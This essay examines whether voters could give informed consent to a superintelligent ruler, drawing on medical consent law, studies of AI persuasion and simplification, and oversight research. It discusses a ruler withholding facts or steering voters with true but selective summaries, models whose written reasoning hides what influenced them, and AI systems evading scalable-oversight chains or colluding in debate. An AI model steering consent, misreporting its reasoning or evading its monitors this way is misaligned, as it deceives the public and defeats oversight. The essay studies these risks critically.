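A superintelligence could easily face a situation that neither drug case covers. It might know about risk C and want to tell everyone, but no human could grasp what C is. C could be fairly ordinary. A four-year-old whose family moves abroad may lose her first language, and with it much of her closeness to her grandparents. She would mind this very much if she could grasp it, but her parents cannot explain it to her. A superintelligence might foresee a loss like that for adults.

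There is a fair case for treating this as honest ignorance. Bromwich and Millum define fraudulent disclosure as *voluntarily* withholding or misrepresenting a fact, and the ruler would not be withholding C voluntarily. Voters could hardly expect it to explain what no explanation could convey. They would also be no worse informed than someone who joins a drug trial when nobody knows all the risks, and people can validly consent to such trials.

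Millum and Bromwich describe a researcher who explains a study in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish. They think this controls what he learns "just as surely as if she did not tell him at all", and they make a similar point about scientific jargon. A ruler that published ten million pages of accurate but incomprehensible explanation would control what people learn in the same way, on a larger scale.

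The ruler's defenders could answer that the researcher should have found an interpreter, whereas nobody can interpret for the ruler. But suppose she is on an island where no one speaks both languages, and the next boat is a month away. It would be strange to call the man's consent valid because translation was impossible. She can't be blamed for failing to explain the study, but she still may not enrol him.

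The comparison with withholding seems stronger, because the ruler would know about C and could probably predict who would vote no if they understood it. A researcher who has never heard of C doesn't know whether it would change the participant's mind, so she can't use it to steer him. If the ruler told people only that there "may be unknown risks", it would mislead them, because it would already know about the risk.

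Another of Bromwich and Millum's cases suggests that the ruler would do better to say when it is withholding information. A man who refuses to support adulterers asks a researcher whether she or her colleague has ever been unfaithful. The answer might decide whether he joins her study, but she has no right to reveal her colleague's private life. Bromwich and Millum think she must tell him that she is withholding the information and let him decide whether he can make a sensible choice without it.

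A superintelligence could likewise disclose that it knew of a risk it could not explain, roughly how likely and how bad the risk was, and what share of voters would refuse consent if they understood it. Anyone can understand that last figure. If it was 70%, the ruler should probably not be asking for consent, and if it was 2%, C would be much less worrying. This disclosure would end the concealment, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the figure and whether to accept a risk they could not understand.

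Telling people that you are withholding information does not always excuse withholding it. Bromwich and Millum imagine a researcher who accepts a lucrative contract not to reveal a drug's risks, and tells participants about the contract. They think she should not have signed it, because she already had a duty to disclose those risks. AI companies could end up in a similar position. If they could build a ruler whose reasoning people could follow, but built an incomprehensible one because it performed slightly better, they would be partly to blame for whatever it could not explain.

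### Who would do the telling

Before the system exists, its makers may know little more than what they intend it to do and how earlier systems behaved. They would have to tell voters that it may carry unknown risks, which would be an honest disclosure if they had looked hard for those risks. Once the system existed, it could say far more about how it would govern, but it would also have a stake in whether voters consented.

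This is true even if the ruler means well. If it expects to prevent ten million deaths a year, it will want people to say yes for the sake of those who would otherwise die. Spence and McLellan both kept quiet partly because they thought informed patients would make the wrong choice. A ruler with the same attitude and much better predictions would be even more tempted to withhold information.

Millum and Bromwich's rule depends on what the person asking for consent knows, which creates a loophole when the system knows things its makers don't. If the makers asked for consent, and the system had not told them a fact that might change people's minds, they would not have withheld it. But a hospital could not avoid warning its patients by sending a porter who didn't know the risks to collect their signatures. It makes more sense to require disclosure of whatever either the makers or the system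 knows. The makers should therefore have to ask the system for any such facts well before the vote, and publish its answer.

### What could go into plain words

Much of the material information would not require anyone to follow the machine's reasoning. Robinson expected doctors to discuss a treatment's hazards, its alternatives and the likely results of having no treatment. The Declaration of Helsinki, in the 2013 version that Millum and Bromwich quote, also requires researchers to disclose their funding, their conflicts of interest and each participant's right to withdraw. Someone writing a leaflet about a proposed ruler today could adapt these requirements and explain in ordinary language:

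- what goals the makers trained the system to pursue, which goals take priority when they conflict, and how sure the makers are that it really has them;
- what it may not do, and whether anything except its own good behaviour would stop it;
- every serious failure in testing, including any attempt to mislead the testers, and how long it took them to notice;
- who could remove it, how long that would take, whether anyone has rehearsed it, and how long removal would remain possible;
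- who owns the system, who could alter it, and who would profit from a yes vote;
- what would happen after a no vote, and what other arrangements are available;
- what nobody knows, including any questions on which the makers' own experts disagree.

The most important disclosure is probably how the ruler could be removed, because people who can remove a ruler can recover from many of its other faults. This may also be the hardest disclosure to make honestly, because the makers could describe the legal procedure precisely without knowing whether it would work on a system much more capable than they are.

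Even an accurate leaflet can be inadequate disclosure. Kerr and Reed write that a doctor does not do her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that the patient can't reasonably be expected to grasp. Bromwich and Millum add that anyone asking for consent should take account of known misunderstandings. In their example, a doctor learns that patients often mistake research for personal treatment but keeps recruiting them for studies as before. They think she has not properly fulfilled her duty to disclose. The same would be true of organizers who knew that voters were misreading their leaflet and sent it out unchanged.

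### Withholding information for people's own good

Under the legal doctrine of therapeutic privilege, a doctor may withhold a fact if she reasonably believes that hearing it would seriously harm the patient. Robinson accepted the privilege but warned that, without strict limits, it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". The privilege does not allow a doctor to hide a risk just because the patient might refuse a treatment he needs. Spence had no evidence that Canterbury was too fragile to hear about paralysis, and Kerr and Reed held that the exception did not cover McLellan's silence. The American Medical Association's code of ethics allows the privilege only in emergencies when the patient cannot make a decision.

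A benevolent ruler could use the privilege to withhold the facts that mattered most to the decision. If it was convinced that its rule would save millions of lives, it could regard any fact that might lose it the vote as harmful for people to hear. A ruler that expected to do more good would therefore disclose less.

A ruler's decision to withhold information would also be difficult for anyone to check. In Singapore a doctor who withholds a material fact has to justify it in court, and other doctors can testify about whether the patient was at risk. To review the ruler's decision, judges would have to learn the secret and predict how the public would react to it. If the ruler could predict this far better than the judges could, they might have little choice but to accept its word.

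The best argument for giving the ruler this privilege comes from the Singapore judgment. The court extended the privilege to some patients who are legally competent but whose ability to decide is appreciably impaired, including certain elderly people to whom it may be "impossible or extremely difficult to explain the true reality". A doctor may withhold information from such a patient in view of the treatment's benefit, its relatively low risk, and the probability that, even with help, the patient would refuse it because of a misunderstanding caused by the impairment. A superintelligence could argue that every human being is in this position compared with itself, and that people might reject an enormous benefit because of a mistake no explanation could correct.

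People might refuse because of a misunderstanding, and some might die as a result. But the court had in mind treatments of relatively low risk, and handing over a government is not low risk, even if the ruler means well. The court was also describing people who are impaired compared with ordinary adults. If the standard is a superintelligence, everyone is impaired and the exception covers the whole population. The extension is contentious even for patients. Koh notes in *The Trojan Horse of Therapeutic Privilege in Hii Chii Kok* that the same judgment rejected an "unapologetically paternalistic" test for medical advice, and the title suggests that some of the paternalism returned.

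A ruler could still keep some secrets for ordinary reasons. It would not have to publish instructions for making a plague, or details that would help someone sabotage its off switch. It could tell people that it was withholding something and roughly why. Robinson suggested that a doctor who cannot safely inform a patient might have to inform a close relative instead. For a whole country, the nearest equivalent would be a few people the public trusted to hear the secret and judge whether it was worth keeping.

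## Whether a simplified explanation can be enough

Even if nobody wanted to keep secrets, a leaflet about a superintelligent ruler would leave out nearly everything, as every leaflet about heart surgery does. Leaving facts out is harmless if they would not have changed the reader's decision, so a summary is adequate for a person if she would make the same choice if she knew and understood everything.

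Let *F* be all the facts and *S* a summary of them. Let *B*(*x*) be the choice that is best by the person's own values, given information *x*. The summary is adequate for her if

*B*(*S*) = *B*(*F*).

Suppose the woman with the failing heart valve would accept the operation only if her chance of dying in surgery was below 5%. Her leaflet reads "a few patients die during this operation", and she signs. If the true figure is 1%, the leaflet is adequate, because the exact number would not have changed her mind. If it is 8%, the leaflet is inadequate, because she would have refused. A vague summary is safest when the facts are far from the point where someone would change her mind. That point differs between people, so the same leaflet may be adequate for her but not for a more cautious patient.

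She can't apply this test herself, because the leaflet's wording is the same whether the figure is 1% or 8%. When a summary fits two possible sets of facts that call for different choices, only someone who has the missing facts can tell whether it is adequate. A reader without those facts can judge a summary adequate only if every possibility it leaves open calls for the same choice, and even then someone has to check that the summary is true.

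A summary can pass the test without anyone understanding anything. If a superintelligence could predict what each voter would choose with full knowledge, the word "yes" would be an adequate summary for millions of people. They would make the right choice the way Lazar's lucky man with the horoscope does. Adequacy is therefore a minimum requirement, which rules out summaries that lead people to accept what they would have refused with full knowledge.

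### What shorter forms achieve

Doctors and medical researchers have tried for decades to simplify their explanations. Since a 2018 revision, the Common Rule, which governs much American research on people, has required consent forms to begin with a short summary of "key information". The summary must help people see why they "might or might not want to participate", so it has much the same purpose as the adequacy test.

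In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve research participants' understanding. Videos and rewritten forms often made little difference, and extra conversation with a person seemed to work best. In 2013, Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 methods tested in randomized trials and reported better results for rewritten forms, and longer conversations also did well.

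In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. Each person read one of three consent forms, chosen at random, and then answered 14 questions without looking back at it. One form came from a real trial and had 21 pages. The researchers cut it to 14 pages in plainer language, with tables of risks, and also wrote a three-page form based on a government template for key information.

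| Form | Average score | Could name the drug's most common risk | Felt well informed | Would probably join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 21 pages | 65.7% | 31% | 93% | 29% |
| Medium, 14 pages | 79.3% | 68% | 96% | 19% |
| Short, 3 pages | 69.3% | 57% | 96% | 19% |

The medium form clearly did best, and the short form did not score significantly better overall than the long form. Nearly everyone felt well informed, including the many long-form readers who could not name the most common risk, so people are evidently poor judges of how much they have missed.

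The last column is this trial's closest test of whether a simplified explanation is enough. The differences in it could easily be due to chance, which might suggest that shortening the form did not change people's decisions. But similar totals can hide individuals who changed their minds in opposite directions, and even the readers of the long form did not understand all the facts. In a better experiment, researchers would ask each person to decide after reading the summary, teach her everything else, and ask her again. They could probably do this for a stroke drug, but not for a ruler whose reasoning is incomprehensible, because they could not teach her everything else.

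### Letting a language model simplify

Language models can now simplify text cheaply for anyone who wants it. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google randomly gave 4,563 people either original or simplified passages on subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, which many readers had found very hard. Readers of the simplified text were also more confident, although they still got more than half the questions wrong.

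There is less evidence from real patients. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, only a few of them randomized trials. In one of these, heart patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks of an X-ray examination of their arteries better than patients who had only a doctor's explanation. In another, men talked to ChatGPT before seeing a doctor about a vasectomy. Their doctors thought the men understood the operation better, and the appointments were about three minutes shorter.

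Most of this research measures how readable or clear a text is, which is easier to measure than whether people understand it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American medical centres, lowering their reading level from about the fourteenth school grade to the ninth. The review also covers studies of AI-written forms in plastic, oral and general surgery, but none of them showed that patients understood more or decided better. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrite 33 Chinese counselling consent forms, nearly all from universities. Ten volunteers rated the new versions as clearer, but nobody tested what the volunteers had understood.

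Even proper tests mostly ask people to recall facts. The questionnaire in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* had eleven factual questions and only one that asked people to apply what they had read, by working out whether they were eligible for the study. A voter might remember everything in a leaflet and still not understand what it meant for her farm.

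Simplifying an explanation can also remove what matters most. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite seven Korean hospitals' liver surgery forms so that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old could follow them, while keeping all the essential information. Liver specialists then rated both versions without knowing which was which. On average, they scored the simplified descriptions of risks about a sixth lower, a statistically significant drop in one of the researchers' two analyses. The model had usually kept the list of complications but cut details about their severity and when they were likely. For instance, liver failure was still listed, but a patient might no longer learn that her own condition made it much more likely.

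The specialists could notice this because they already knew how dangerous liver failure is. A patient who saw only the simplified form would have found it clear and complete.

Guidroz and colleagues tried to automate the specialists' job. A second AI model divided each original passage into separate claims and looked for each one in the simplified version. It subtracted four points for a false statement, two for a missing claim and one for a loss of detail. This scale seems sensible for a general reader, but no fixed scale can account for which details matter to each person. Replacing "8% of patients die" with "a few patients die" would count only as a loss of detail, yet it would change the heart patient's decision.

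### How a true summary can steer people

Nobody in the Korean study was trying to get patients to agree. A summarizer who wants agreement can do a lot to get it without saying anything false. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who must report honestly to a judge but can choose what kind of investigation to carry out. The same arithmetic applies equally to government.

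Suppose a ruler needs people's approval for each of its proposals. By the people's own standards, 30% of the proposals are good and 70% are bad. They know these odds but can't judge any particular proposal, and they approve one if it is at least 50% likely to be good. With no other information they would reject every proposal, although they would approve the good 30% if they knew everything.

The summarizer now designs a test that every good proposal passes and 3 in 7 bad ones also pass. It publishes these pass rates, runs the test honestly and recommends whatever passes. Of 100 proposals, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 70 × 3/7 = 30 bad ones. A recommended proposal therefore has a 30/60 = 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for people to approve it. They approve all 60 without having been deceived about the odds.

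| What people know | Approved out of 100 | Good | Bad | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall odds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The summarizer's recommendations | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

People who require a 50% chance that a proposal is good are treating the harm of a bad proposal as equal to the benefit of a good one. By that measure, the summarizer's recommendations leave them no better off than if they had rejected everything, even though they approve twice as many proposals as they would with full information.

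The summarizer could not get any more approvals this way. If 31 bad proposals passed, a recommended proposal would have only a 30/61 chance (about 49%) of being good, and people would ignore the recommendations. In general, if a share *p* of proposals is good and people require a probability of at least *t*, where *t* is greater than *p*, the summarizer can win approval for at most a share *p*/*t* of proposals. Stricter voters are therefore harder to steer. If they required a 90% chance, they would approve about 33 proposals in 100, and only about three of those would be bad. The same reasoning applies to a single referendum on superintelligent rule if the shares are read as probabilities.

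If the summarizer did not care whether people approved, it would have no reason either to let the 30 bad proposals through or to keep them out. To keep them out, it would also have to want people to choose as they would with full knowledge. A summarizer with that aim would recommend only the 30 good proposals.

A well-meaning ruler might not have that aim. The 30 bad proposals that pass might include a ban on alcohol that the ruler sincerely believes would do people good, but that people would reject if they fully understood it. The people in the example also know exactly how often bad proposals pass. Real voters would be in a weaker position, because nobody would know that about a first superintelligent ruler.

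Medical researchers have a milder version of this problem, because they need volunteers. According to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, more than 80% of people in one survey reported understanding a cancer trial better, and being more interested in it, after reading summaries by GPT-4. They may have been more interested because they understood the trial or because the summaries made it sound attractive, and we can't tell which from their answers. TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* describes a 2026 paper in which Rudra and colleagues propose making neutrality the default for AI systems that explain trials. They would ban instructions that encourage recruitment, have independent experts examine how developers tune the models, and have ethics committees keep records of instructions and answers. A country could adopt similar rules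 for a system that explained a referendum, though an ethics committee might not recognize subtle steering by an AI much cleverer than its members.

### How far facts can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well current AI systems can steer people. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with each position out of 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation.

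Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than models that used moral appeals or stories. Each extra checkable claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

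The false claims seem to have been mostly a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's minds even though 95.7% of its claims counted as accurate, and it made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier experiments. That is only one chatbot, but the result suggests that a rule against false statements would not stop a superintelligence from steering voters.

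Some of these people may have changed their minds because they learned something relevant, which is what a good explanation should achieve. But the researchers assigned the models both left-wing and right-wing positions. Models that persuade people to support opposing policies can't all be moving them towards the views they would hold if they knew everything.

Two of the results are more encouraging. The 2026 study found that people were harder to persuade when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so a ruler that wanted a yes vote should have to say so. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring arguments to each person increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring about a machine that explains a referendum to each voter separately, though a superintelligence might be much better at tailoring than 2025 models were.

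### Summaries of a machine's own reasoning

A superintelligent ruler would often have to explain its own decisions, and the language models of 2025 were unreliable at explaining theirs. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

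*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the total while another part worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had probably learned how to explain addition from human writing, separately from learning how to add, so its explanation could be wrong without any intention to deceive.

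Chen and colleagues could catch the omissions only because they had planted the hints and knew what an honest explanation should contain. Nobody would have that advantage when a superintelligent ruler explained its pension policy, even if it understood itself far better than these models did.

A voter who authorizes a ruler also authorizes its future decisions, and she needs to know its true reasons to predict them, even if generous pensions might keep her from caring what those reasons are. If the ruler says that it closed a hospital to save money, she will expect it to build hospitals when money is plentiful. If it actually closed the hospital because it had concluded that people over 80 should not have surgery, its later decisions will surprise her, even if the closure did save money.

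### Why a sketch is enough for surgery

All expert advice leaves things out, so anyone who refused to act on a summary could not act on expert advice at all. If a woman agrees to open-chest surgery on a heart valve after a conversation and a leaflet, hardly anyone would call her consent invalid. It seems unfair to require a fuller explanation for voters just because their ruler would be more intelligent than a surgeon.

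Accepting a patient's consent based on a simplified explanation but rejecting voters' consent would be unfair if both explanations were equally reliable. The patient's explanation works partly because she knows the kinds of outcome it describes. She can imagine being short of breath or taking pills every day, so she can decide how much each would matter to her. Voters could do much the same with taxes, prisons and hospital queues. They would have more trouble if a superintelligent ruler changed their lives in ways nobody had experienced, because they couldn't judge from a word like "disruption" how much they would mind.

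Other surgeons know what the patient's surgeon knows, and any of them could read the leaflet and object that it understated the danger, as the liver specialists did in Korea. This protects her even if she never asks for a second opinion, because her surgeon knows she could. A first superintelligent ruler might have no equals to contradict it, unless its makers built several superintelligences or found someone else who could check its summaries.

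Past cases may matter most to whether a simplified explanation is enough. Thousands of earlier operations provide the death rate in a surgical leaflet, and they also show whether earlier leaflets left out anything important. Some patients found out too late that they had not been told something they needed to know. A few of them, including Jerry Canterbury and Nadine Montgomery, went to court. Doctors now have to disclose more as a result, and today's leaflets partly reflect what earlier patients wished they had known. The first leaflet about a superintelligent ruler would have no past cases to draw on, so people could find out what it left out only by living under that ruler.

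Surgeons sometimes have no past cases either. In December 1967, Christiaan Barnard performed the first human-to-human heart transplant on Louis Washkansky, who lived for 18 days afterward. Barnard had told Washkansky and his wife that the operation had an 80% chance of success, although he had no basis for that figure.

Barnard's "80%" was a dreadful summary, but it may still have been adequate for Washkansky. He was dying and had no other treatment, so he might well have agreed even if Barnard had said 20% or admitted that he had no idea. A country with a tolerable government has much more to lose, and a modest difference in the risk would change many voters' minds. A crude summary would be much more likely to mislead them than people in a famine or a civil war, who might accept a superintelligent ruler on almost any odds.

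## Whether trusted intermediaries can understand on people's behalf

A specialist can tell what a simplified consent form leaves out, but a patient can't. Medicine relies heavily on people who know more than the patient to check the details for her. Before anyone invites a patient into a clinical trial, a research ethics committee reads the full plan and decides whether the risks are reasonable given what the trial might achieve. If the committee rejects the trial, patients are never asked to join. An American committee must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution.

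During a large clinical trial, a data monitoring board studies the results as they come in. Doctors and patients usually can't see these results, because knowing which treatment was ahead might change how they behave. The board may therefore know something material that the participants don't, and it can recommend changing the trial or stopping it early.

A man who offers a kidney to his brother gets more personal help. American transplant centres must give living donors an advocate from outside the transplant team. The advocate checks that the donor understands what he is giving up and that nobody is pushing him into it.

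None of these intermediaries consents for anyone. An ethics committee can approve a trial, but patients must still agree to join it. The committee rejects bad trials, so patients can choose safely among the rest while knowing much less than the committee does.

### A filter and a thin consent

A country could try the same division of labour. A commission of engineers, economists, lawyers and ordinary citizens might spend several years examining the proposed terms of superintelligent rule and reject any that were unreasonable. Voters would then need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to refuse, and which of their rights would change, which is roughly what Millum and Bromwich require. Sreenivasan's argument for accepting poorly informed consent likewise applies only to trials that have passed ethical review.

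The vote would also bind people who opposed it, so the commission would have to ask whether the terms were fair to them. Ethics committees rarely face this question.

The commission would also have to be able to recognize bad terms. Ethics committees can do this because their members understand the trials or can consult someone who does, such as a pharmacologist who can see that a dose is too high. If nobody on the commission could foresee what the terms would lead to, its approval would reassure voters without protecting them. Voters who understand little of the terms can reasonably consent only if someone they have good reason to trust understands the terms well.

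### Relying on people who know more

It is often reasonable to trust someone whose reasons you can't follow. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig uses his own belief in relativity as an example. He struggled with first-year calculus, cannot read the physics, and suspects that he could never understand the evidence. But he has good reasons to think that physicists have good reasons for accepting the theory, and he argues that this is enough to make his belief rational. If he insisted on working everything out for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

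Hardwig also describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Dozens of physicists spent years collecting and analysing the data, and many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. He suggests that the group may have known something that no member knew individually. A commission could likewise divide a superintelligence's reasoning among a thousand people, each checking a piece, if the reasoning were merely very long. This would not work if single steps were beyond human thought, because nobody could check those steps.

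A patient can ask her family doctor whether a cardiologist is any good. Hardwig points out that checking one expert by asking another only lengthens the chain of reliance, which must end with someone who has the evidence. In his examples, that is always a person or a group of people. If only the superintelligence could understand the evidence about its own rule, every chain would end with the superintelligence, which is also the one asking for power.

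Hardwig thinks a layman who accepts that someone is an expert can't rationally reject the expert's opinion, unless he suspects that she is biased, dishonest or covering for a colleague. This is a claim about what to believe, and a patient can believe everything her cardiologist tells her and still refuse the operation. In the same way, even a voter who trusted the commission completely would still have to decide whether to consent.

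### Goldman's five signs

When experts disagree, a novice has to choose between them without becoming an expert herself. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Voters could try to use all five to judge a superintelligence, or anyone who vouched for it.

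A novice usually can't judge experts' arguments directly, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while another keeps failing to. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, although a polished debater can fake it. A superintelligence would probably have an answer to every human objection whether it was right or wrong, because it would be so much cleverer than its critics. Its success in argument would therefore be little evidence that it was right. It would be better evidence if the critic were another superintelligence.

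Agreement seems more promising, since thousands of scientists might endorse the ruler. Goldman's warning is about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. He gives a precise condition. Suppose expert X believes some claim *H*. Expert Y's agreement is additional evidence for *H* only if

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

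Y does not have to be completely independent of X. She could hear X's reasons, look for flaws and find none, as long as she would have had some chance of finding a flaw that was there. But if scientists endorsed a superintelligence because it had persuaded them, it might have persuaded them just as easily if it were mistaken. Copies of the superintelligence would be even worse intermediaries, since they would probably repeat its mistakes.

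Credentials also reflect agreement with experts, who award them for mastering what the experts already know. Human examiners could certify that a machine knew medicine or law as well as a person does. They could also check some answers they could never have produced themselves, such as the solution to a puzzle, but they could not certify abilities whose results they had no way to check.

To show how interests matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that research sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research sponsored by drug companies. Voters don't need to understand chemistry to use a fact like that. They could likewise ask who paid the commission, and whether its members would get jobs or shares if the vote went through. Checking for interests works well for judging people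 but badly for judging the superintelligence, because voters can't see its goals.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she knows something they don't. A superintelligence could build an impressive record by predicting storms, repairing power stations and curing diseases.

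Some political promises, such as keeping the electricity on, are like the eclipse prediction in that everyone can eventually see whether they came true. Others never become that easy to check. If the ruler abolished prisons and crime fell, people might never know whether crime would have fallen anyway. A long record of correct predictions is also better evidence of the machine's competence than of how it would use power it had never held.

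The reliability of these signs is disputed even for human experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, questions whether novices can reliably settle expert disputes by assessing the experts. If they can't, people will do no better at assessing machines. Still, the signs would help voters choose human intermediaries, and checking for bribes and broken promises is better than choosing at random.

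### Who could be the intermediary?

A human intermediary could find out who owned the superintelligence, watch a rehearsal of its removal, and confirm that the legal text matched the leaflet. But if its reasoning was incomprehensible, she could not foresee where it would lead any better than voters could. An AI intermediary might be able to, but voters would then have to trust that AI, which they would find as hard to judge as the superintelligence.

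Trusting an AI adviser is a smaller step than trusting a ruler. The adviser would have one job and no power, and people could test it beforehand in ways they understood. But if voters followed its advice, a mistake could put a bad ruler in charge of everything.

Voters can't see whether the ruler means well, so they need an intermediary who would catch a bad ruler and notice a good one's mistakes. Researchers are working on three methods that might let people rely on a more capable machine without simply taking its word.

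### A chain of slightly stronger checkers

Even if people can't check a superintelligence, they may be able to check an AI that is slightly cleverer than they are. That AI could check a slightly cleverer one, and so on up to the ruler. Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) estimated how well such a chain would work by having language models play four games. In each game, a "Guard" tried to catch or contain a "Houdini" trying to get past it. In one game, Houdini hid a fault in a computer program and the Guard had to find it; in another, the Guard judged a debate.

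The researchers measured how the models' skill at each game rose with their general ability, and used this to calculate the best number of links. More links make each gap smaller and each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of ten links is 95% reliable, the whole chain works about 60% of the time (0.95^10). For the chain to be 99% reliable, each link would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

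"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" models a chain of AI systems in which each oversees a stronger one. It considers a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer, or Guard, and the final system trying to evade oversight, or Houdini. In chess, a player with that lead would average about 0.91 points per game. Even with the best number of links, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. The rates fell further when the final system was stronger. The games are crude, and a well-meaning ruler wouldn't be trying to evade oversight, so these figures can't be used to estimate how likely a real chain would be to fail, but they do show how quickly small failures add up.

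Much of the understanding is also lost along the chain. The AI at the top might know exactly why a term was dangerous, but each checker below it would have to simplify the explanation for the next. The voters might be told only "don't sign this". They could sensibly follow that advice without knowing what the danger was.

### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed letting two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. The judge would only have to notice which debater had been caught lying, rather than work out the answer.

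*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results since then. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Those judges lacked access to the text rather than the ability to understand it. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

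Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, a single AI argued for one answer while people questioned it, and accuracy did not improve (it went from 51.3% to 48.8%). People therefore have some reason to want an opponent to argue against a machine that explains why it should rule. Even with an opponent, though, the judges were wrong more than two-fifths of the time, and random guessing would have been right about half the time. When the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy reached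 65.3%, which is still a poor basis for handing over a government.

Replacing the people with AI judges does not reliably solve the problem. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, made no significant difference to the accuracy of several other models, and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Theorists are trying to design debates that come with guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate (2026)* proposes rules that protect a judge of limited ability even in the worst case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* covers one person questioning one model, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If those rates were 30% and 10%, a false claim would pass a single check at most 40% of the time, and would pass ten independent checks at most about once in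 10,000 times. But nobody knows the two rates for claims about superintelligent rule, and a person who can't understand a claim might carry out every check wrongly.

All these experiments used questions that a person could have settled by reading up on the subject. If two superintelligences disagreed about a danger for which people have no concept, the judge would have little to go on except their manner. Advanced debaters could also cooperate to deceive the judge, as Engels and colleagues warn. If both debaters mean well, the greater worry is that they make the same mistake and neither points it out.

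### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers produced by an AI model. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with some code in Lean, the program that checked the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Mathematicians can rely on a proof checked in Lean without following it, provided they read the statement it proves.

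Lean can do this without being intelligent. Its chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, emphasizes in *Lean* (2026) that the part everyone must trust, the kernel, is small, and that people can export a proof and check it with a different program. Hardwig's scientists had to trust one another because none of them could repeat all the work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians likewise tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust, but can build on a formally checked result wherever it comes from. Such a proof is reliable even if the machine that produced it has terrible motives. Formal proof is the best answer to the problem of finding an intermediary because the checker can be much simpler than the people who rely on it.

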